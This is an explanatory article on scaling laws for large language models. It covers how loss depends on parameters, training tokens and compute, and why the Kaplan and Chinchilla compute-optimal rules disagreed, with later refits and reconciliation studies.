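# Training data, parameters and compute in large language models: what the scaling laws say and why they are poorly understood

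## Parameters, training data, compute and loss

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since about 2018, developers have improved them largely by using more adjustable numbers in the network, more training text and more computation. As all three increase, the models' average prediction error falls along smooth curves. Researchers have fitted simple formulas, called scaling laws, to these curves. A laboratory that can afford to train its largest model only once uses such a formula to choose the model's size beforehand.

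The scaling laws are formulas that summarise measurements, and no agreed theory yields them. They relate a few quantities, which don't include abilities such as translating a letter or finding a bug. Most of the vocabulary comes from two papers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how prediction error depends on network size, the amount of text and the amount of computation. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) revisited the question with larger networks and tested its answer on a model named Chinchilla.

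### What a transformer does, and what training changes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Their collection of web pages contained about 16 billion words, or 23 billion tokens, which is roughly 1.4 tokens per word.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with an attention step, which updates every vector with a weighted sum of information from the other vectors. The network computes the weights from the vectors, so they differ from one text to the next. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, illustrates this with the name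 Franklin, which needs different associations near "DNA" than near "$100". A feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. In models that generate text, a mask blocks information from later positions, so the result at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. After the last layer, the network calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again.

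The parameters are the numbers in the matrices that carry out these steps, and N is the number of parameters. For a transformer of standard proportions, Kaplan and colleagues give N ≈ 12 × layers × width², where width is the length of each token's vector. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 48 layers and a width of 1,600, so the formula gives about 1.47 billion parameters. The table that assigns a vector to each vocabulary entry adds another 80 million. Kaplan and colleagues exclude this table from N, while Hoffmann and colleagues include it, which matters much more for small networks than for large ones.

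Training sets the values of the parameters, which start out random. At each position in a real text, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program compares them with the token that actually follows. The program calculates how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the error. These slopes together form the gradient. The program then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Each update averages over a large batch of text. Chinchilla's batches held 1.5 million tokens in the first part of training and 3 million in the second, so training took several hundred thousand updates.

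The right answer at each position is the next token of the text, so no person has to label anything, and developers can train on trillions of tokens. D is the number of tokens the network processes in training, counting a text twice if it is processed twice.

### Loss

The loss, written L, is the error that training reduces. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all the tokens in a text.

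Suppose three successive tokens are "rain", "fell" and "overnight", and the model, given the true text before each one, assigned them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.00. The loss on this passage is their average, 2.0 nats per token, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.

A loss of 2.0 nats corresponds to a probability of e⁻² ≈ 0.135 per token. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the true tokens. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 multiply to 0.0025, about the same as three probabilities of 0.135. Their ordinary average is higher, about 0.22. The 0.135 figure also doesn't mean that the model's top guess is right 13.5% of the time, because the loss depends only on the probability of the true token, not on its rank.

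A network that assigned equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 32,000, the size of Chinchilla's, would have a loss of ln 32,000 ≈ 10.4 nats. An untrained network starts near this value. A loss of zero would require certainty about every next token, which is impossible on ordinary text because most sentences can continue in more than one way.

Small differences in loss are hard to interpret. Hanada notes that lowering the loss by ΔL multiplies the probability of an n-token text by e^(nΔL). An improvement of 0.01 nats therefore makes a 1,000-token passage about 22,000 times more probable under the model, but raises the probability of a typical single token by only about 1%. These figures don't establish whether a user would notice the difference. Losses per token are comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way, because longer tokens are harder to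 predict. To compare models with different vocabularies, researchers use bits per byte, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Large Language Models* as independent of the tokenizer.

### Compute

Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications). Kaplan and colleagues estimate it by treating nearly all the work in a transformer as matrix multiplication, in which each parameter multiplies one number from a token's vector and the product is added to a running sum. Each parameter therefore requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass, from token to prediction, takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters.

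The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as many. At each layer the program has to find how the error depends on that layer's parameters, and also how it depends on the layer's input, because the calculation for the layer beneath needs the second result. Each of these costs about as much as the forward step did, which adds 4N. Over D tokens the total is

C ≈ 6ND

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (7.0 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the stated budget of 5.76 × 10²³. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would take almost 19 years to train it.

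Hoffmann and colleagues checked the 6ND estimate by counting operations one kind at a time for six models of up to 6.8 billion parameters, and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The agreement is looser for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, whose compute budget Chinchilla had to match. The formula gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher, while the original figure was 5.76 × 10²³ and a finer count came to 6.3 × 10²³. Two runs described as using the same compute may therefore differ by ten or twenty per cent, depending on how the operations were counted.

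The formula also omits the part of attention that compares positions with one another. The ratio of this part's compute to the rest is the context length divided by 12 times the model's width. At GPT-2's width, that is about 5% for a context of 1,024 tokens, but at 100,000 tokens this part would take about five times as much compute as everything else.

Since N and D together determine C, a developer with a fixed compute budget can choose only how to divide it between parameters and tokens. Doubling the parameters means halving the tokens. The choice also affects how much compute the model needs after training. Running a finished model takes only the forward pass, about 2N operations per token, so a smaller network uses less compute for every token it processes.

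### A power law with an offset

Let X be any one of N, D or C, with the others large enough (or, for C, well enough divided) not to hold the model back. The usual formula for the loss is then

L = E + A / X^α

E is the irreducible loss, the level that L would approach if X grew without limit. The excess loss, L − E, follows a power law, with the constant A setting its scale. Increasing X by a given factor always reduces the excess loss by the same proportion. Plotted against X with logarithmic scales on both axes, the excess loss is a straight line, and the exponent α determines how steeply it falls. The curve for L itself flattens as it nears E.

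To halve the excess loss, X has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/α). Small differences in α thus make enormous differences in cost.

| Exponent α | Excess loss left after a tenfold increase in X | Increase in X that halves the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89% | about 1,000,000-fold |
| 0.10 | 79% | about 1,000-fold |
| 0.34 | 46% | about 8-fold |

Published exponents vary widely, but they often describe different things. Kaplan and colleagues obtained 0.050 for compute using a formula without the constant offset E, so their exponent applies to the whole loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34 is for parameters and applies only to the part of the loss that a larger network could remove. Without an offset, the predicted loss also approaches zero, and Kaplan and colleagues accept that the real loss must level off before reaching it.

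Hoffmann and colleagues model loss as the sum of a constant offset, E, of 1.69 nats and two power-law terms, one for the limited size of the network and one for the limited amount of training data. With their fitted constants, Chinchilla's parameter term is roughly 0.08 nats and its data term roughly 0.16, which gives a predicted loss of about 1.94 nats. Almost nine tenths of that is E. A network eight times larger, trained on the same number of tokens, would lower the loss by about 0.04 nats. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal predictor, but they estimated it from the fit and did not measure it directly.

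### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is next-token training on a large body of text, and the loss in the formulas above is pretraining loss. It produces a base model, which is trained only to continue text. Hanada notes that a base model asked a question may respond with a list of similar questions, since a document could plausibly continue that way.

Post-training changes the parameters further so that the model answers and acts as its developers want. In instruction tuning, the model trains on pairs of requests and suitable responses. Hanada describes an early project that used up to 30,000 examples from each of 62 datasets, and a later one that got good results from only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two responses. A second network learns from these choices to score new responses, and further updates to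 the model make high-scoring responses more probable.

The effect of post-training can depend on model size. In the early instruction-tuning project, researchers tuned models on all but one kind of task, then tested them on the kind they had held back. Tuning improved performance on it in models of 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it in models of 8 billion or fewer. A pretraining loss curve would not have shown this difference.

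### How loss falls, why it falls, and what the model will do

Discussions of scaling often run together three questions that call for different kinds of evidence.

Researchers measure how loss falls with scale by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text (Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400), recording the losses and fitting a formula. They can then check the formula by training a larger model.

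A good fit does not explain why loss falls in that way. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, observes that a scaling law may summarise empirical behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. An explanation would have to derive the power law, and preferably its exponent, from facts about text, networks or the training procedure. Several incompatible derivations might fit the same curve.

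A language model's loss is only a loose guide to how the model will behave. Loss is an average over every token in a test text, including common words and punctuation, so two models with equal loss can make their errors in different places. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every part of the Pile, a varied collection of documents, although Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained some of the test material. Its gains elsewhere were uneven. On a test of truthful answers, it scored 43.6% without worked examples, against Gopher's 29.5%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it did better than Gopher in 51, equally well in two and worse in four. One of the four was college mathematics, where it scored 32% against Gopher's 37%, though a gap of five points on one short exam could be chance. The text the two models generated without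 a prompt was about equally toxic according to an automatic classifier, with a mean score of 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher.

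## How loss falls with scale, and how to split a budget between parameters and data

The first systematic measurements of these curves varied the amount of training data. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained networks for machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition on training sets of increasing size. In each field, the error on new examples fell as a power law in the size of the training set. Improving a network's design lowered the curve but didn't appear to change its exponent.

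The measured exponents were smaller than the 0.5 that earlier theoretical work typically predicted. They ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, according to a summary on ETF Trends that the researchers apparently wrote themselves. Halving the error takes four times the data at an exponent of 0.5, about seven times at 0.35, and about 20,000 times at 0.07. Hestness and colleagues knew of no theory that explained the measured values.

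Early studies fitted curves that related error to the amount of data alone. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) objects that these studies showed a power law exists but gave no way to predict the error of a specified model, and no efficient way to find a model that would follow the curve. To predict a particular model's error, researchers had to vary the size of the network and the amount of data together.

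### Three power laws from small transformers

Kaplan and colleagues did this for language models. Their transformers ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They isolated the effect of parameters by training networks of many sizes on the full training set until the loss had almost stopped falling. They isolated the effect of data by training one 36-layer network on subsets of the text, stopping each run when the loss on held-out text no longer improved. For compute, they found the network size with the lowest loss at each level of compute, then corrected for having used the same batch size, about 500,000 tokens, in nearly every run.

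In each case a power law without an offset fitted the results.

| Quantity increased | Exponent | Range of the fit | Fall in loss when it doubles | Fall in loss when it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 0.076 | about a million-fold | 5% | 16% |
| Training tokens, D | 0.095 | over a hundredfold | 6% | 20% |
| Compute, C | 0.050 | about a hundred-million-fold | 3% | 11% |

Each row applies only when the other quantities don't limit the model's performance. If a developer enlarges the network but keeps the same text, the loss soon falls less than the table predicts, because the network begins to overfit, learning peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to other text. Kaplan and colleagues calculated from a joint formula for N and D that the data must grow as N^0.74 to limit overfitting, so a network eight times larger needs about five times as much text.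 Hestness and colleagues had found instead that the best model size grows more slowly than the data.

The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. At a fixed number of parameters, Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, and the loss changed by only a few per cent. A wide network of 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. The results also carried over to text from other sources. The loss was higher on books and Wikipedia than on web pages like those in the training set, but it fell in parallel as the networks grew. These two findings are a large part of why a formula containing only N and D can be useful.

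### A rule that favoured large networks

In Kaplan and colleagues' runs, larger networks needed fewer tokens to reach any given loss. Each token takes more compute to process in a larger network, but up to a point the saving in tokens more than makes up for this. Their fits implied that the way to reach a given loss with the least compute is to train a large network and stop when its loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Reaching the same loss by training a smaller network to within 2% of its final loss would take nearly three times as much compute.

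The best number of parameters then grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best network is more than five times larger and is trained on less than twice as much text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "Big models may be more important than big data."

Developers built their models accordingly. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that by 2022 the largest language models differed widely in size, but most had been trained on about 300 billion tokens.

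| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their own formulas could not hold indefinitely. If data grows only as C^0.27, the loss predicted from compute must eventually fall below the loss predicted from the amount of data. They estimated that this would happen near 10²⁴ FLOP, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, to within about a factor of ten either way, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Gopher's training run used about two thirds of that compute.

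### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues re-examined which N and D give the lowest loss for a given C. They trained over 400 networks, most with more than 500 million parameters, and estimated the answer in three ways.

Hoffmann and colleagues paid particular attention to the learning rate, the number that sets how far each update moves the parameters. The rate usually rises during a short warm-up, then falls over a long decay. The developer has to choose the length of the decay beforehand. The team found that planning the decay for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one clearly worsened the final loss, so they matched the decay to each run's length.

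**The envelope of training curves.** "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" reports training networks of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, with four runs at each size whose planned lengths spanned a factor of 16. Each run gives a curve of loss against compute spent so far. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, the researchers found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its size and the tokens it had processed. These points form the lower edge, or envelope, of all the curves. Power laws fitted to them gave parameters (N) and tokens (D) each growing as C^0.50, where C is compute.

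**Curves at fixed compute.** They chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget they trained networks of many sizes, each on just enough tokens to use up the budget. The plot of final loss against size is U-shaped, because networks that are too small can't make good use of so much text and those that are too large see too little of it. They fitted a parabola to each curve to find its lowest point, then fitted a power law to the nine minima. The best N grew as C^0.49 and the best D as C^0.51.

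**A formula with five constants.** They gathered the final losses from both sets of runs and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

to all of them at once. The fitting program adjusted the five constants to bring the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses as close together as possible, with a penalty (the Huber loss) that limits the influence of runs far from the curve. This gave exponents of 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D.

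All three results imply that parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate, far from the exponents of 0.73 and 0.27 that Kaplan and colleagues found. The fixed-compute method gave similar exponents on two other datasets, 0.50 for N on web pages and 0.53 on computer code. Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a small direct comparison of the two rules at 10²¹ FLOP, where the older rule gives an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters and theirs gives about 2.9 billion. They trained networks of 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions, and the smaller network finished with the lower loss.

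For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the envelope gave a best size of 67 billion parameters, the fixed-compute curves gave 63 billion and the formula gave 40 billion. That budget is nearly 200 times the largest in the fixed-compute experiments, so all these figures are extrapolations.

### Deriving the best split

The formula has the advantage that anyone can work out the best split from it with a little calculus. Training compute is C = 6ND, so a fixed budget means D = C/(6N). Substituting this for D leaves a function of N alone:

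L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the middle term shrinks and the last term rises, because a larger network leaves compute for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero. Differentiating with respect to N, setting the result to zero and multiplying by N gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

This condition has a simple reading. Making the network 1% larger lowers the parameter term by about α per cent. Paying for that with 1% fewer tokens raises the data term by about β per cent. At the best split, the gain and the loss are equal. Solving for N and D gives

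N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The two exponents always add up to 1, and they are both one half if α equals β. If β is larger than α, the shortage of data fades faster than the shortage of parameters, and more of any new compute should go into the network.

The numbers depend on whose constants one uses. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original runs from the position and colour of the points in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. The original constants were off because the fitting program had stopped too early. The refitted formula is

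L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For C = 5.76 × 10²³, C/6 is 9.6 × 10²². The constant G comes to 0.120 and the exponent for N to 0.5126, so

N ≈ 0.120 × (9.6 × 10²²)^0.5126 ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁰

That is about 72 billion parameters, which leaves compute for 1.33 trillion tokens. The parameter term is then 0.081 nats and the data term is 0.077.

The original constants, before rounding, were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. They give G = 1.30, an exponent of 0.4565 for N, and a best split of about 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. The refit removes the conflict between the formula and the two other methods. It also agrees with the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built, which was much closer to the refit's 72 billion parameters than to 40 billion.

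A developer who had followed the original constants would hardly have been worse off. According to the refitted formula, a 40-billion-parameter network trained on 2.4 trillion tokens has a loss only 0.003 nats higher than the lowest possible for the same compute. Loss changes very little near the optimum, so choosing a model size that is wrong by almost a factor of two does little harm, but the exact optimum is also hard to measure.

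### Twenty tokens per parameter

If N and D both grow as the square root of C, the ratio between them is the same at every budget. In the envelope estimates, a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens, one with 10 billion on 205 billion, and one with a trillion on 21.2 trillion. These estimates are the source of the well-known rule of 20 tokens per parameter, and Chinchilla was trained at exactly that ratio.

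With D = 20N, the compute formula becomes C = 120N². A developer can divide the budget by 120 and take the square root to get the model size. For Gopher's budget, this gives 69 billion parameters. Doubling the model's size takes four times the compute, because the amount of text has to double too.

By this standard, GPT-3 had far too little training data. A 175-billion-parameter model should have 3.7 trillion training tokens, about twelve times as many as GPT-3 had, and more than six times Gopher's compute budget.

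The exponents matter more than the figure of 20 when extrapolating to much more compute. If compute grows a million-fold, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls by about 30% with the refitted constants, but by a factor of nearly 600 with the exponents of Kaplan and colleagues.

The rule minimizes the training compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss, but developers often train smaller models on more tokens than it recommends because smaller models cost less to run. The figure of 20 can also vary with the quality of the text. Besiroglu and colleagues note that Bi and colleagues (2024) also found that parameters and tokens should grow roughly in proportion, but with fewer tokens per parameter when the text is of higher quality.

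### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their estimate by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher. Both networks have 80 layers, but Chinchilla's vectors are half as long, so it has a quarter as many parameters. They trained it on four to five times as many tokens.

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tests. It averaged 67.6% against 60.0% on the MMLU exam questions, and 65.1% against 54.4% on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of language and reasoning problems. On reading-comprehension questions from secondary-school exams, it scored 82.3% against 71.6%. Its advantage was much smaller on some common-sense tests, and both models scored 81.8% on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations. Chinchilla also takes about a quarter as much compute per token to run.

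The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the split. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with AdamW, a newer version of the Adam algorithm used to train Gopher. They also kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, changed the tokenizer slightly and drew on the sources of text in different proportions. In their smaller experiments, networks trained with AdamW reached a lower loss than those trained with Adam. They also trained Chinchilla only once. The 10²¹ FLOP comparison is the cleaner test of the rule, though much smaller.

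The refitted formula gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement the split alone could explain.

| Model | Irreducible loss | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher has more parameters, which lowers its predicted loss by about 0.03 nats, but less training data, which raises it by almost 0.06. Chinchilla's predicted loss is therefore 0.026 nats lower, which means that it gives the true next token a probability about 2.6% higher on geometric average.

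The measured difference was probably larger than the formula predicted. On the web pages in the Pile, Chinchilla's loss was 0.667 bits per byte and Gopher's was 0.691. If a token is about 4.3 characters long, as it was in Kaplan and colleagues' data, the gap is about 0.07 nats per token, more than twice the prediction. The conversion is approximate, and the formula wasn't fitted to the Pile, but a gap this large suggests that the better training algorithm, the other changes or some overlap between the training and test texts also contributed.

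Lowering the loss by even 0.026 nats through scale takes a lot of compute. The formula implies that a model with the best split would match Gopher's predicted loss with about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of Gopher's budget. But the formula doesn't predict how much a reduction of 0.026 nats, or 0.07, would raise a model's MMLU score. Hoffmann and colleagues found Chinchilla's 7.6-point advantage over Gopher by testing both models.

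### Why the two laws disagreed

Both groups trained transformers on large collections of English text and fitted power laws to the same kind of loss, but the earlier group found that the parameter count N should grow with compute C as C^0.73, while the later group found C^0.50. At Gopher's compute budget, the earlier rule gives a network of several hundred billion parameters and the later one gives about 70 billion.

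Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had planned the same long decay for every run and used losses from partway through as the results of shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were worse than those of a short run whose schedule matched its length. This made training on less data look less effective than it is, which Hoffmann and colleagues argued contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Their argument was plausible, but they hadn't shown that the schedule changes the exponent.

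Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, looked instead at the vocabulary table, which Kaplan and colleagues left out of their parameter counts and Hoffmann and colleagues included. The table grows in proportion to the width, while the parameters in the layers grow as the cube of the width if the network gets deeper at the same rate. From the sizes of the networks in the Chinchilla experiments, Pearce and Song obtained the relation

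total parameters = n + 47,491 × n^(1/3)

where n is the number of parameters outside the vocabulary table. A network with a billion parameters in its layers has another 47 million in the table, or less than 5% of the total. A network with a million in its layers has 4.7 million in the table, over four fifths of the total. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' networks were small enough for this to matter.

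The exponent goes up because almost all the parameters in a very small network are in the vocabulary table, so the true size grows only as the cube root of n. The parameter term therefore falls as n^(−α/3). With the refitted constants, replacing α with α/3 in the exponent β/(α+β) raises it from 0.51 to 0.76. At intermediate sizes, a straight line on logarithmic axes fits the relation between the best n and compute fairly well over a limited range, although the relation isn't a power law.

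Pearce and Song tested what Kaplan and colleagues would have found if the Chinchilla formula were correct. They used the formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 networks, with n from 790 to 1.58 billion, and estimated the exponent without counting the vocabulary table. They got 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones. They also trained five real networks with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. From the same runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary table.

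Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked at a scale much closer to that of the original experiments. They started from the fact that Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted their exponent of 0.73 for batch size, and that the unadjusted exponent was 0.88. Porian and colleagues approximated the original set-up with networks of 5 to 901 million parameters, obtained a similar exponent and then changed one thing at a time. They analysed over 900 runs on two collections of web text, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb.

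| Set-up | Exponent for N on OpenWebText2 | Exponent for N on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Output layer counted as well | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warm-up shortened as well | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Training settings tuned for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The output layer, which calculates the next-token probabilities, uses compute for every token, so leaving it out understated the compute of the largest networks by about 10% and that of the smallest by about 90%.

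The warm-up had lasted about 1.6 billion tokens in every run, however small the network. At small budgets, the best run should have used no more than that in total, so small networks had to train past their best stopping point to finish the warm-up. This inflated the best number of tokens at small budgets, so it appeared to grow more slowly with compute than it really did, and the best number of parameters appeared to grow faster. Porian and colleagues instead made the warm-up last for as many tokens as the network has parameters.

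The tuning step mainly concerned the batch size. With 500,000 tokens per batch, the best small networks received only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues used small networks to search for better batch sizes, learning rates and values of a setting that controls how the training algorithm averages past gradients. They then used the trends to choose values for larger networks.

Learning-rate decay had little effect on the exponent. Matching it to each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The final set-up kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up and still gave 0.50 on RefinedWeb, so careful decay can't be necessary for the Chinchilla result. In Pearce and Song's small experiments, matching the decay to several run lengths even raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49. Porian and colleagues found that decay did lower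 the loss itself, and that this benefit lasted at larger budgets.

The two reconciliations agree that the way of counting was a major cause, but they disagree about how much it explains. Pearce and Song account for almost the whole difference between 0.50 and 0.73 by counting alone. Porian and colleagues keep their tuned settings and get back to 0.72 by restoring both the old way of counting and the long warm-up. Their experiments are better evidence about what happened in 2020, because they reproduced that warm-up and used roughly a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song did. The artificial curves show only that counting alone could have produced a figure near 0.73.

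Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which might have biased their result towards agreement with Chinchilla. They think this probably didn't affect the result much, partly because the settings also worked on the second collection of text, which they hadn't used for tuning. Other groups have reached different ratios. Hu and colleagues, for example, found that a higher ratio was best and attributed this to improvements in model design since Chinchilla. Porian and colleagues used most of the same improvements and still got a ratio close to 20, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

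The same errors affected the estimate of how fast loss falls with compute. When compute is split optimally between parameters and data, the formula predicts that the excess loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), an exponent of about 0.18. Ten times the compute reduces the excess by about a third. For a model like Chinchilla, this is about 0.05 nats, or less than 3% of the total loss, whereas the power law of Kaplan and colleagues predicts 11%. Pearce and Song attribute the difference to the uncounted parameters, the small networks and the missing offset. Porian and colleagues fitted a curve with an offset to their own small networks and obtained an exponent of about 0.1.

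## How precisely the curves are known and how far they can be extended

The constants in a scaling law are statistical estimates. Researchers fit them to a limited number of training runs, most of them small, and then use them to plan a model that may need hundreds or thousands of times as much compute. An error too small to notice among the small runs can become large when the curve is extended that far.

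### From training runs to a forecast

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) divides the work of estimating a scaling law into four stages: choosing which models to train and how, training them, measuring their loss, and fitting a formula. The formula is then used to forecast the loss of a larger model. Error can enter at every stage.

What researchers can learn from a fit depends on which runs they include. If all the networks are about the same size, for example, their losses contain little information about the effect of size. The learning rate, batch size and other settings chosen for each run also affect the fit. Settings that suit large networks better than small ones raise the losses of the small ones and make the curve look steeper than it is.

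Training involves chance, because the parameters start at random values and the texts come in a random order. In the datasets that Mlodozeniec and Frei studied, each loss came from a single run, so the data don't show how much the loss would vary if the run were repeated. Besiroglu and colleagues also noticed five Chinchilla runs, all with very few tokens per parameter, that ended with unusually high losses for no clear reason, and left them out of their main fit.

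Researchers measure the loss on a test text they choose, and constants that describe the loss on web pages may not describe it on computer code. To fit the formula, they also choose a measure of its error and a program that searches for the constants that make this error smallest. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 50 scaling-law papers, more than half of which didn't fully describe how they fitted the formula.

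Extrapolating also means assuming that the formula still holds beyond the measured range and that the developer trains the large model in the same way as the small ones. The small runs alone can't confirm either assumption.

### The replication of the Chinchilla formula

The errors in the original Chinchilla formula came from the fitting and from how the paper reported the result. Hoffmann and colleagues hadn't released a table of their runs, so Besiroglu and colleagues had to recover the data from a chart. The chart's file contains drawing instructions that give each point's position, but they had to estimate each loss from the point's colour. The scale has only 256 colours, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01 nats.

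Their new fit, whose constants the previous section used, matched 90% of the recovered runs more closely than the published formula did. They traced the difference to two mistakes.

The more serious problem was that the fitting program stopped too early. It did so because it averaged the misfit over the runs instead of adding it up, which changed the scale of the number it was minimising. Hoffmann and colleagues have confirmed this.

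The other mistake was rounding. The main text of the paper gives the data exponent β as 0.28, while comments in its source files give 0.2849. The small difference matters because the formula raises a huge number to this power. For 10¹¹ training tokens, rounding β increases the data term by about 13%, or 0.04 nats. For Gopher's compute budget, the best model size is about 32 billion parameters with the rounded constants and 40 billion with the unrounded ones. Restoring the missing digits therefore removes only part of the conflict with the other two methods, and the rest came from the early stop.

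The early stop also made the result look far more certain than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew random sets of runs from the original set, allowing repeats, fitted the formula to each and recorded how much the constants varied. But the program stopped early on these sets too, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and the fits were almost identical. The paper reported that the exponent for the best model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455.

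When Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the bootstrapping, they got a standard error of 0.018 and an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide as the original. The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so narrowing it 50-fold would require 2,500 times the replication's 240 runs, or 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had between 400 and 500 runs.

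The width of the interval comes from the original runs rather than from errors in reading the chart. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, tested this with a program that extracts coordinates from vector figures much more precisely. They recovered 115 runs from a chart with the loss on one axis, and their interval was about 0.045 wide, around a central value of 0.50.

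If a developer extends the curve to a thousand times more compute, a change of 0.018 in the exponent changes the recommended model size by only about 13% and the ratio of tokens to parameters by about 28%. Errors of this size waste little compute, because loss changes little near the best split between parameters and tokens.

### Errors in the parameter counts

The replication corrected the fit but accepted the published sizes of the networks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that these sizes were ambiguous as well. Hoffmann and colleagues had listed the parameter counts and dimensions of 50 networks. When Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the counts from the dimensions in the standard way, all 50 differed from the published figures, by 3.6% to 15.2%. Counting five matrices in each attention step instead of the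 usual four reproduced 44 of the published figures, but that doesn't establish which counts are correct.

They fitted the formula again with each set of counts, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter. It fell by about 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute with the published counts and by about 0.6 with the standard ones, but the uncertainty is too large to be sure that the trends differ.

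Schaeffer and colleagues then distorted the counts to find out what would break the rule. Multiplying every count by the same factor mainly changed the constant A. This changed the best ratio, but that ratio still stayed constant as compute grew.

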